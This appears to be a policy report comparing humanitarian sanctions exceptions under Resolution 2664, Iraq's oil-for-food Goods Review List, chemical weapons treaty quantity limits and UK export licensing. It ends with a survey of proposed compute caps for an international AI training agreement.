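A UN agency that pays a listed North Korean ministry to truck medicines no longer needs a letter from the 1718 Committee, but it still needs a bank to send the money. A bank in London or New York follows British or American law and will refuse the payment if that law still forbids it, whatever the Security Council decided. Resolution 2664 obliges governments to change their laws, but it does not force banks to handle transfers.

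### Why the exceptions for Somalia and Afghanistan had little effect at first

In *Landmark UN Humanitarian Sanctions Exemption Is a Massive Win*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Crystal (2023) describes how slowly the earlier exceptions worked. The Council created the Somalia exception in 2010, as a famine that would kill 258,000 people was developing. Aid groups still feared legal action under American sanctions policy and criminal law, so they held back from work the UN now allowed. Drought, war and the armed group al-Shabaab also caused the famine, and nobody can say how many deaths the legal fears added.

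In Afghanistan, the UN human rights office saw "no significant progress" in financial flows four months after the Council adopted the exception. It blamed cautious banks and the American freeze on Afghan state assets held abroad. An exception for aid payments could have eased the banks' caution but not the asset freeze.

Banks are cautious about charities because a charity's transfer earns them little, takes time to check, and could lead to a fine. Many therefore restrict or drop charities as customers instead of judging each payment, a form of over-compliance known as de-risking. According to Crystal, some even take a government licence as a warning that the charity's work is close to illegal.

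Habits like these can last for years after the law changes. One aid organisation said that the 2010 exception for Somalia had only recently changed behaviour as intended (Debarre, *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, International Peace Institute, 2024). Resolution 2664 may work faster, since the Somali exception needed regular renewal for its first ten years.

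### American, European and British law

The United States acted first, announcing its changes on 20 December 2022, eleven days after the vote (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Implements Historic Humanitarian Sanctions Exceptions*, 2022). It used general licences, which permit a class of transactions without an application. OFAC (2022) added a licence for non-governmental organisations to 29 sets of sanctions regulations, including many unrelated to the UN.

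This licence is broader than Resolution 2664 in some ways. A charity can use it without taking part in a UN appeal, and it covers education, peacebuilding and support for democracy. But it is narrower on payments. A charity may not knowingly send money to a party under American sanctions, except for taxes, fees, import duties, permits, licences and public utilities. Resolution 2664 would let a charity buy electricity from a listed authority and hire its trucks, but this licence would allow only the electricity, even if no other trucks were available.

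North Korea was not among the 29, but a second rule, OFAC's *Addition of General Licenses for the Official Business of the United States* (2022), updated the North Korea licences for the US government and for certain international bodies, including the UN, the two international Red Cross organisations, and Gavi, which funds vaccines. The licence for international bodies also covers their grantees and contractors. Unlike the equivalent licence in the narcotics programme, it has no general ban on paying listed parties, so a UN agency could hire the army's trucks without breaching these regulations. An American charity working on its own had only its older, more limited licence.

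The charity had to wait another 14 months, until OFAC's *North Korea Sanctions Regulations* (2024) took effect on 16 February 2024. The regulations let charities pay the North Korean government reasonable taxes, fees and utility bills, and deal with government bodies where their work requires it. Charities may also support schools, but not the teaching of mathematics, science or computer programming. They may not enter partnerships with the army, police or intelligence services, except as needed to move authorised goods in or out. One expert welcomed the change, according to NK News' *US eases restrictions on humanitarian and journalism activities in North Korea* (2024).

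The licence also has a condition that brings back some of the prior control Resolution 2664 removed. At least 30 days before starting work, the charity must send the US State Department a report with one of these:

- the 1718 Committee's approval and the request that led to it;
- a request or notification that the charity has sent, or will send, to the Committee;
- a detailed explanation of why it needs neither, covering the goods, their value, the parties, the banks, the activities and the dates.

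The State Department then has two weeks to tell the charity that it may not use the licence. So an American charity relying on this licence must report to the US government first, and can be refused, even for a payment that needs no UN consent. This is still much better for the charity than a hold, because the wait is fixed and the charity can go ahead if it hears nothing. It can also send the report while its request for pumps is pending in New York, but it can't ship the pumps until the Committee agrees.

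In February 2023 the European Union added the exception to six sets of sanctions, including those on Somalia, Yemen and Haiti. In March it did the same for its sanctions on North Korea and seven other sets, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption*. By November 2024, 34 of the EU's 41 sanctions regimes had a humanitarian exception, Debarre found, and 31 of these copied the resolution's wording exactly. Uniform wording makes a bank's job easier, but it also keeps the resolution's gaps, so a charity funded entirely by private donations may have as much trouble qualifying for the EU's exception as for the UN's.

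In Britain, *The Sanctions (Humanitarian Exception) (Amendment) Regulations 2023* (2023) came into force on 9 February 2023. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Sanctions (Humanitarian Exception) (Amendment) Regulations 2023* (2023) lists North Korea among the amended sanctions. British law adds a requirement that the payer believe the activity is necessary for aid or basic needs and have no reasonable cause to suspect otherwise.

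| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First changes took effect | December 2022 | February 2023 | February 2023 |
| North Korea | Updated licences for international bodies in December 2022, wider licence for charities in February 2024 | March 2023 | February 2023 |
| Which charities qualify | Any that is not itself under sanctions | Mostly those on the resolution's list | Close to the resolution's list |
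| Sanctions the UN did not impose | Exceptions in most programmes | Exceptions in many regimes | No general exception as of November 2024 |

### One payment, from donor to aid worker

Suppose a European government gives an American charity $50,000 to vaccinate children in a district that a UN-listed armed group controls. The group charges $500 for a permit to enter. Several people have to be satisfied before an aid worker can pay it.

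The donor makes the first checks. Under rules that copy the resolution, it needs to know that the charity is a covered provider, so it asks for the UN response plan or appeal in which the charity takes part. It will probably also want to see how the charity checks its partners and reports losses. Donors can set stricter terms than the law does. Some want the final recipients screened against sanctions lists, which many aid groups refuse to do because they want to help people according to need alone. Debarre reports that some development donors have agreed to drop this requirement, but that others still impose strict clauses.

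The charity then has to make sure that American law allows the payment. OFAC's *Supplemental Guidance for the Provision of Humanitarian Assistance* (2023) describes the licences as "self-executing", which means that no official confirms the charity has read them correctly. A permit fee is on the list of allowed payments. The charity should record why it needs the permit, who will receive the money and how it checked the price. If the group insisted that the charity also hire the group's trucks, the charity would need a specific licence from OFAC, unless another licence applied.

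When they process a charity's payments, American banks may rely on the information they have in the ordinary course of business, unless they know or have reason to know that a payment is outside the licence. A grant agreement and a budget could therefore be enough. In practice, a bank may ask for the names of local partners and recipients, which a charity cannot always give without endangering them. Explaining the exceptions to the bank's head of compliance can help. One organisation in Yemen got blocked payments released quickly this way.

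If the charity's bank has no direct link with a bank in the country, a correspondent bank has to carry the money between them. The correspondent usually has no history with the charity and sees little more than the payment message, so the message should state what the payment is for and which licence covers it. OFAC has tried to reassure foreign banks that they do not risk American sanctions by handling payments the licences would allow an American to make.

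A local bank or money-transfer company pays out the money. It wants to know that the transfer is lawful and, presumably, that foreign banks won't cut it off for accepting the money. In Libya and north-west Syria, some transfer companies that used to refuse aid groups now serve them. Where no company will serve them, aid groups turn to hawala, a network of brokers who move money outside the banks. Hawala transfers are hard to trace, so a bank that refuses a payment out of caution may make diversion harder to detect.

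Finally, the aid worker pays for the permit. The worker should know the usual price, get a receipt and note the official's name. If the official asks for $5,000 instead of the usual $500, the worker should call the office before paying, because the extra $4,500 may not be a fee.

Every institution in this chain is allowed to handle the payment, but none has to. If the three banks each independently refused one payment in ten, 27% of payments would fail. A bank's refusal can therefore delay aid much as a hold in the 1718 Committee does, although a charity can look for another bank and has no alternative to the committee. Finding another bank is harder for payments involving North Korea. OFAC allows American banks to process charities' transfers to and from the country, but that permission doesn't make the business more attractive.

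### Has access to aid improved?

The legal changes are well documented, but a new regulation or notice does not show that more aid reached people. Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh (2024), in *Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures*, list the steps that UN bodies, the European Union and four countries took, and say that dozens of states had put the exception into effect. By late 2024, six sanctions committees had published guidance on it, starting with the 1718 Committee in June 2023, while eight regimes had none.

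Debarre looked for the exception's effects on aid through roundtables and interviews with aid workers, officials and people from the private sector. In Yemen, one organisation found it easier to hire medicine suppliers and transport companies. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, aid groups could support health services in areas held by the M23, a listed armed group. An organisation in the Sahel signed a funding agreement that it said would have been unthinkable without an exception.

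These accounts of access are useful, but the study does not count payments or deliveries before and after the resolution, or make comparisons with places where the rules stayed the same. Many of the people interviewed wanted the Council to keep the exception in the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions, which was the study's first recommendation. Ireland, which drafted the resolution with the United States, paid for the study. The accounts could all be true, but people whose payments still failed may have had less reason to take part. The examples of better access do not include North Korea.

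The study's most precise figures come from the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), a large aid organisation. Banks investigated 40% fewer of the NRC's payments in the months after the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, but by November 2023 the NRC reported that de-risking had risen by 300%. If both figures measured the same thing, 100 problem payments would have fallen to 60 and then risen to 240. The figures may not be comparable, since investigating a payment is not the same as refusing it, but citing only the fall would be misleading. Debarre thinks the rise probably had to do with outside events and the practices of some correspondent banks, not with the exception.

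The UN's own reporting has different limits. The Emergency Relief Coordinator's yearly briefings to the committees rely on aid providers, which the Council asked to answer requests for information within 60 days, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022). Their answers can provide information about access, such as the aid they delivered and the problems they noticed. But the providers report on themselves, and without a comparison, their answers cannot show how much of the aid depended on the exception.

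The Secretary-General published his report on 8 September 2023, one day before the Council's deadline. It covers the humanitarian harm that UN sanctions cause, which is a broader subject than whether the exception works. The report also came only six months after the EU extended the exception to North Korea, too early to say much about its effects there.

A repeated survey of aid organisations could measure access properly if it asked the same groups each year how many transfers they sent, how many were delayed or refused by banks, and what they cancelled as a result. It would also need figures from before December 2022, which few organisations are likely to have. Surveys from 2025 or later would be especially useful, because the Council made the exception to the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions permanent in December 2024. Debarre expected that to reassure banks, but her study came out a month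 before the change and could not test its effect.

### Has anyone abused the exception?

India had warned that terrorist groups would pose as charities. The resolution's first protection against this is its list of providers. A sham charity would have to get into a UN appeal or persuade a covered organisation to take it on as a partner. The second is probably easier, since large agencies work through many local groups and cannot know all of them well.

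Apart from the provider's reasonable efforts, the safeguards work mostly after the money has moved, through the yearly briefings and the committees' monitoring of diversion.

According to Debarre, by November 2024 aid organisations, governments and UN sanctions experts had reported no evidence that the exception had led to diversion and no significant increase in "incidental benefits", meaning the taxes, fees and similar charges that listed parties collect from ordinary aid work. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly anyone checked.

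For ISIL and Al-Qaida, the absence of reported abuse is some evidence that the exception was not abused. The UN's Monitoring Team for these sanctions was working throughout, and governments that had doubted the exception, such as India and Russia, had good reason to publicise any case they found. But two years is a short time to uncover hidden payments in a war zone. Armed groups also stole aid before 2022, so it is hard to link a loss to the exception.

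The finding on incidental benefits is weaker. Before the resolution, aid groups treated such payments as "don't ask, don't tell", in Debarre's words. Nobody can show that the payments stayed level without knowing how large they were before. If groups now speak more openly, as she suggests, reported payments could rise while actual payments fall.

In North Korea, almost no one was looking for diverted aid. The Panel of Experts, which was supposed to help the 1718 Committee with monitoring, ended in 2024. International aid staff were still largely shut out late that year, so few outsiders were there to notice a missing shipment. Little aid was getting through either, so there was less to steal. The lack of reported diversion is therefore almost no evidence of what would happen if large-scale aid resumed.

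### Who carries the risk of a mistake?

An exemption letter gives a charity some protection, because if a customs officer questions its X-ray machine, the charity can show that 15 governments agreed to that machine for that hospital. Under the standing exception, the charity has only its own judgement and records to rely on. If it was wrong about whether a payment was necessary, or whether it counted as a covered provider, the exception never applied and the payment may have been illegal. The resolution gives the committees no role in settling these questions in advance.

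National authorities then decide what happens to the charity, and their approaches differ. OFAC says it does not focus on enforcement when urgent aid in a dangerous place ends up with members of a listed group without the charity's knowledge, but this guidance does not have the force of law. American prosecutors can also use separate criminal laws against "material support" for terrorist organisations, which can cover even incidental help and apply to charities that hold a licence, as Crystal points out. In Britain, a note written at the time of the payment would help a charity show that it reasonably believed the payment was necessary.

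Large agencies can manage this risk more easily than small charities, because they have lawyers and can withstand losing a dispute. A small charity may prefer to wait for a letter, or to avoid the district altogether. Debarre suggests that governments could help by giving banks "letters of comfort", promising not to pursue them for certain humanitarian transactions and to reduce the penalty for honest mistakes. The same promise to charities would restore some of the certainty of an exemption, and a government could make it without needing 14 others to agree.

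The Committee acts by consensus, so when a shipment needs its prior consent, one member can stop it even if it is harmless. A standing exception replaces that consent with checks afterwards, but one member can still stop the Committee from responding to real abuse, for example by blocking a warning to member states about a particular provider. National authorities can investigate without the Committee, but they need evidence, and for North Korea the Committee no longer has a panel to help gather it.

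## Exceptions defined by list, by quantity and by type of licence

Under Resolution 2664, an aid group must judge for itself whether a payment qualifies. Other rules also let people act without asking a committee each time, but they depend on facts that are easier to check: what an item is, how much of a substance a laboratory makes, or whether an exporter meets the conditions of a published licence. The UN's sanctions on Iraq, the Chemical Weapons Convention and British export controls each provide an example.

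### Iraq's lists of permitted and restricted goods

The Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Without oil revenue Iraq could not import enough food and medicine, and living conditions had deteriorated sharply by 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. The Council responded with the oil-for-food programme, which started in December 1996. Iraq sold oil, the buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and the UN paid suppliers of civilian goods from it.

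A sanctions committee, known as the 661 Committee after the resolution that created it, reviewed the contracts. Any member could delay one indefinitely, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*. Members often cited missing technical specifications or a possible military use. UN News' *Iraq* describes a week in May, probably in 2001, when the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and put another 24, worth $238.4 million, on hold. One electricity contract accounted for $147 million of the new holds. The total on hold was then about $3.7 billion. By late June 2002 it had passed $5.4 billion, across 2,202 applications.

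The Council had already tried listing permitted goods in Resolution 1284 (1999), which told the committee to approve lists of food, medicines, and basic medical, agricultural and educational supplies. Suppliers of listed goods then only had to notify the UN. This helped with simple goods, but the value of holds kept rising, probably because the lists left out the expensive items that members worried about, such as power equipment and locomotives. Those holds also made the permitted goods less useful, since food arriving at a port still had to be moved by truck.

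Resolution 1409, which the Council adopted on 14 May 2002, reversed the approach. It relied on a list of restricted goods, the 332-page Goods Review List, which the Council had approved in draft the previous November (United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001)). Military goods remained banned. Civilian goods that were not on the list no longer needed the committee's consent. The procedure, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002), had four steps:

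1. The exporter's government or a UN agency sent the contract to the Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN office that ran the scheme. The office registered it within ten working days.
2. Experts from the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq and the International Atomic Energy Agency had ten working days to compare the contract with the list. If they did nothing, it counted as approved.
3. If the experts found no listed or military item, the contract went ahead. If they found a listed item, only that item went to the committee, and the supplier could ship the rest.
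4. The committee had ten working days to decide on the listed item. If it did nothing, the item counted as approved.

A committee member could still ask for more information. If the committee did not respond within 20 working days of the supplier's answer, the request was again approved by default. The committee also had to explain any refusal, and the applicant could ask it to reconsider. A member could therefore still block a listed item, but no longer by leaving the request unanswered.

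### What happened to the held contracts

The new procedure began modestly. In one week of July 2002, the UN approved just over $7 million of held contracts, according to UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002). By the end of the year, the experts had reassessed 1,860 held contracts and found no listed goods in 969 of them. The UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003) says that these included medicines, water-treatment equipment, generators and pumps. So about half of the reassessed contracts had been on hold over goods that the Council left off its own list of concerns, even though that list was very long.

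The improvement was smaller in money terms, because those 969 contracts made up only 34% of the value. The experts still had questions about 753 others, worth almost $2.6 billion. Part of the backlog also disappeared because the UN returned contracts to the governments and agencies that had submitted them, which then had to apply again.

Only 193 of the contracts reviewed under the new procedure, or 4.2%, contained a listed item. The committee had finished with 74 of these by December and had denied or rejected 53 of them. The list seems to have let most goods through and directed the committee's attention to the few that members considered dangerous, as its supporters wanted.

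The same annual report allows a rough comparison with requests to send goods to Iraq outside the oil-for-food programme, which still went through the old no-objection procedure in 2002. The committee blocked 4,218 of the 8,898 requests and put 831 on hold. The procedure probably explains only part of the difference, because the UN did not control the payments for these goods, which gave members another reason for caution.

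The committee also approved a new list of permitted goods in October 2002, this time to reduce the experts' workload. UN officials proposed 5,991 items and the committee accepted all but 103. The Office of the Iraq Programme could approve contracts on its own if they contained only goods on the list. By the end of the year it had approved 198 such contracts, mostly for food and health, worth $327 million in total.

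Neither kind of list could stop corruption. At a hearing in the US House of Representatives, a speaker cited an official American estimate that Saddam Hussein's government had obtained over $10 billion illegally between 1997 and 2002 through surcharges, commissions and smuggling. A supplier could overcharge for permitted goods and secretly return part of the money to Iraqi officials. Checking only whether the goods were on a list would not reveal this. But case-by-case consent had not stopped the corruption either. Most of that period came before the Goods Review List, when 15 governments could examine contracts and hold any they disliked.

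The Council adjusted the list in December 2002 and ordered regular reviews, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme*. When the American-led invasion began in March 2003, the procedure had operated for less than a year. That was too little time to know whether Iraq would have found ways to disguise restricted goods as permitted ones.

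### A list of low-risk goods for North Korea

In 2019 the Panel of Experts recommended a "white list" of goods that could be sent to North Korea without an exemption. Aid groups and Tomás Quintana, the UN's human rights rapporteur for the country, have asked for one too. Ryder and colleagues report that UN sanctions block 59 broad categories of humanitarian goods, including 19 for food and farming, 19 for medicine and 15 for clean water. If the 1718 Committee will not publish a list, aid groups want it at least to explain why it bans particular items within a broad customs code. Park's team argued in 38 North that making charities apply to send wheelchairs and syringes does little for international security.

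The Council already uses a list of this kind in its exception for North Korean aircraft parts. An exception for water filters or hospital beds could work the same way, and those goods would avoid the holds that delayed aid in 2018 and 2025.

There are several reasons to hesitate:

- **Quantity.** A list entry for steel pipes would cover a clinic's plumbing and also a shipload of pipes. The Council could add a yearly limit for each organisation, but someone would have to keep count.
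- **Oversight.** In Iraq, experts read the contracts, UN agents confirmed the arrival of 3,810 consignments in 2002, and the UN held the money. North Korea has no comparable system, and the Panel of Experts no longer exists.
- **Over-compliance.** Banks and suppliers might treat anything missing from the list as forbidden, including goods that no measure bans.
- **Agreement.** The 1718 Committee would have to adopt and update the list by consensus. It may also lack the power, since paragraph 25 of Resolution 2397 provides only for case-by-case exemptions. The Council could create the list by resolution, but a permanent member could veto it.

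The lack of oversight is the most serious of these for generators and vehicles, because the Committee's review is one of the few checks left. It matters much less for wheelchairs, which would be of little use to a weapons programme even if stolen.

The Iraqi procedure also suggests how to handle mixed shipments. If the list covered everything in IGNIS's 109-item shipment except the autoclave and the X-ray system, the charity should be able to send the other 107 items while the Committee considered those two. Otherwise one unlisted item would delay the whole shipment, and the list would help few projects.

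### Small amounts of chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lists the most dangerous chemicals, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, in Schedule 1. A few Schedule 1 chemicals also have peaceful uses. Doctors have treated cancer with a nitrogen mustard, and scientists need small amounts of the poisons to develop antidotes.

The treaty therefore allows Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, in amounts that those purposes justify. Each member state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year. Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex sets further limits on production:

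| Production | Limit | Must the government approve the facility? | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a laboratory, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Less than 100 g a year per facility | No | Neither |
| In a larger facility, for the same three purposes | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year per facility | Yes | Both |
| In one facility per country, for protective purposes | Up to 10 kg a year | Yes | Both |
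| In one "single small-scale facility" per country, for any permitted purpose | The country's one-tonne limit | Yes | Both |

A university laboratory that makes 50 g of nitrogen mustard a year for cancer research needs no approval under the treaty and does not have to declare its production. If it plans to make 150 g, its government must approve the facility and declare it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the treaty, at least 180 days before work starts. The facility must then accept inspections, and the government must report on it every year. The exception for small laboratories does not cover protective work, so a laboratory making the same 50 g to test gas masks would need to be an approved facility.

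The national government gives the approval, so no other country can put a hold on the research. National law can also be stricter than the treaty. Britain, for example, requires a licence to export any Schedule 1 chemical, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Transfers between countries are allowed only between member states, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead. This wait caused problems for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in diagnostic tests. In 1999 the members exempted saxitoxin shipments of 5 milligrams or less from the wait if they are for medical or diagnostic purposes. The governments must still notify the OPCW, but can do so as late as the day of the transfer.

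Dividing production among laboratories would get round the 100 g limit. Twenty laboratories that each make 90 g would produce 1.8 kg without declaring any of it. This would still be illegal if the purpose were a weapon, but OPCW inspectors don't routinely visit such laboratories. The limit also restrains an army, which would want tonnes, more than a terrorist group, since far less than 100 g of a nerve agent can kill people.

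As a further safeguard, the treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, whereas a single member of a sanctions committee can prevent action. But governments seem reluctant to accuse each other so directly, and none requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

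It is hard to say how well the exception for small laboratories has worked, because they declare nothing and nobody has a full count of them. Syria, the best-known violator, did not rely on the exception. It joined in 2013 and gave the OPCW an incomplete declaration, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. A government willing to do that has little need for a research exception. The quantity limits apply only to listed chemicals, and members did not list the Novichok nerve agents until after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, although the treaty's general ban on chemical weapons already covered their use.

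### Individual and open licences for British exports

British exporters need a licence for military goods and for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. They can get one in two main ways. An exporter can apply for a standard individual licence, which covers a set quantity of particular goods for a named recipient, and officials assess the application. Or it can register online for an open general licence, which the government has already published for exporting certain goods to certain countries. Officials do not review these shipments in advance, but the exporter must meet the licence's conditions.

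The individual licence resembles a case-by-case exemption, and the open general licence resembles a standing exception. The open individual licence falls between them, because officials assess the exporter once and then allow repeated shipments, usually for five years.

In 2025 the UK government received 14,849 applications for standard individual licences, 444 applications for open individual licences and 1,192 registrations for open general licences. These figures don't show which type covers more trade, because one registration can cover any number of shipments and the government does not yet publish how much exporters use their licences.

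Of 15,010 decisions on standard individual licences, officials issued 10,414 licences, refused 501 and, in 2,865 cases (19%), told the exporter that it did not need one. British companies evidently also ask for permission they don't need, as IGNIS may have done with its therapy putty. These companies received an answer, unlike some of the UN bodies that put similar questions to the 1718 Committee in 2018.

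The government aims to finish 70% of these applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. Across its old and new computer systems, it managed about 53% and 88%, so roughly one application in nine took longer than 12 weeks. Some exporters waited longer than these figures show, because the new system restarts the count of days when an exporter amends an application. The government has met the 60-day target in only two years since setting it in 2013. No foreign government can veto a British licence, so these delays show that individual review can be slow even without a consensus rule.

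An exporter can appeal against a refusal, and a senior official who did not take part in the original decision reconsiders it. The government decided 91 appeals in 2025, in a median time of 36 days, and overturned four refusals.

### How often exporters break the conditions

For open licences, most of the checking comes later, when government inspectors visit companies and examine their records. They made 383 checks in 2025, up from 270 the year before. The published results are:

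| Type of check in 2025 | Companies | Compliant, or minor errors only | Not fully compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78 | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Routine | 224 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Revisit after a failed check | 60 | 78% | 13% | 8% |

"Non-compliant" means significant errors, such as using the wrong licence or shipping to a country that the licence does not cover. Inspectors found such errors at nearly a quarter of first checks, which is worrying, but the rate among all licence holders may be lower because inspectors prioritised some sites and followed up intelligence. The checks also cover some other kinds of licence, so they do not give a failure rate for open general licences alone. Some of the breaches were missing documents, such as undertakings the exporter should have obtained, which do not necessarily mean that goods reached the wrong person.

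The revisits are more encouraging. Inspectors return to companies that failed, usually within six to eight months, and only 8% failed again. Most companies apparently correct their mistakes once they are told about them. Serious penalties are rare. Inspectors sent 66 warning letters in 2025, and two exporters had a licence suspended. The customs service agreed four settlements over unlicensed exports, worth £4.3 million in total, but there were no convictions.

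A dishonest exporter can name a false customer or route goods through a permitted country. Officials cited the risk of diversion in 437 of the 508 individual licences, including brokering licences, that they refused in 2025. They cannot assess each customer under an open general licence, so they control the list of destinations instead. After Rwandan forces advanced into the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in January 2025, Britain removed Rwanda from four open general licences. It could do this alone, whereas narrowing Resolution 2664 would require a new Security Council decision.

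Britain has two other protections that a simple list lacks. Goods on no control list still need a licence if there are concerns that the buyer wants them for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses. Exporters unsure about a customer can also ask the government for advice. It answered 9,827 such enquiries in 2025 and raised concerns in 1,085 letters. A similar UN service would help a small charity deciding, without an exemption letter, whether to work with a local partner.

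### Comparing the rules with Resolution 2664

Iraq's Goods Review List made approval faster, but UN staff still had to process every contract before the goods could leave. The other rules in the table allow at least some activity without an application.

| | Resolution 2664 | Iraq's Goods Review List | Schedule 1 chemicals | British open general licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule defines | Covered providers and humanitarian purposes | Goods that need the committee's consent | Permitted purposes and amounts | Goods, destinations and conditions |
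| Who decides whether an activity qualifies | The aid provider, although banks and national authorities may disagree | UN experts, or the committee for listed goods | The laboratory below 100 g a year, the national government above it | The exporter |
| When checks occur | Mostly after the payment | Before shipment and on arrival | Before and during production above 100 g, with no routine checks below it | Mostly after export |
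| Typical way round the rule | A sham charity becomes the partner of a covered organisation | A supplier overcharges for permitted goods and pays some of the money back | A producer divides the work among small laboratories | An exporter names a false customer, or a buyer re-exports the goods |

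## Setting up exceptions for compute and research under an AI agreement

An agreement to limit AI training would also need exceptions for harmless work, and its drafters could borrow from the rules for aid payments, Iraqi imports and chemical laboratories. As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training appears to exist.

### What governments have agreed so far

The most advanced agreement is probably the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, according to OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China is not a participant. The convention doesn't provide for monitoring or limiting AI research and development.

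Other agreements are voluntary or cover other subjects. In February, 88 countries signed the Delhi Declaration on AI, but the United States and several others joined only after the drafters added a clause making it non-binding (Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026)). Six American companies signed a White House accord in September, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that nothing in it legally requires them to change their behaviour.

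In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The two governments also planned to exchange methods for testing models and to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), but neither these plans nor the agreement on military decisions limits training.

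Some governments and UN officials want more. In September, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Its foreign minister thought it was too late to ask for a pause but wanted institutions that could set safeguards. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). But Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. UN talks on autonomous weapons also ended in November, with an agreement to keep talking for two more years (Los Angeles Times 2026, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*).

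### The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers have gone further than governments and drafted treaties. The idea of a treaty with a compute cap dates back to at least *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), whose draft included a "Moratorium Threshold". The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, wrote a much more detailed draft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They call their numbers guesses. In the conference version of the paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still say that the political will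 for such an agreement does not exist.

The draft limits training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs). The number 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
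| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless a special exception applies |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban, unless a special exception applies |

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The separate limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using these models, but they think large modifications can be prevented.

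The draft also restricts chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group that hid a cluster of that size could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the cap of 10^24.

A third set of rules in the draft restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training methods that would evade the monitoring, on manufacturing AI chips, and on designing better ones. A division of the coalition's technical body classes each restricted activity as either "controlled", meaning it can continue under monitoring, or prohibited. States may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

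Several activities need no special permission under the draft:

- running existing AI models, as long as any large cluster is under monitoring;
- training with up to 10^22 FLOP;
- research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, if it does not advance general capabilities.

The permission for medical research does not cover the compute used for it. A hospital may study new ways to read scans without approval, but it needs approval to train a model with 10^23 FLOP.

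### Who decides exceptions in the draft

The Coalition Technical Body, which administers the agreement, may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow training above the cap under supervision, or create a "presumption of approval" for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, oversees the technical body. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

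Either of two governments can therefore block an exception, compared with any of the 15 members of the 1718 Committee. If each government independently held 5% of requests, about 10% would be held under the draft, compared with 54% in the committee. This probably underestimates the share held under the draft, because the United States and China compete in AI and each could gain by delaying the other's research. Members of the 1718 Committee were not competing with aid groups such as the Red Cross.

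### Other proposals

Other drafters chose very different caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds while the rest focus on verification. The table uses the paper's figures.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
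| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

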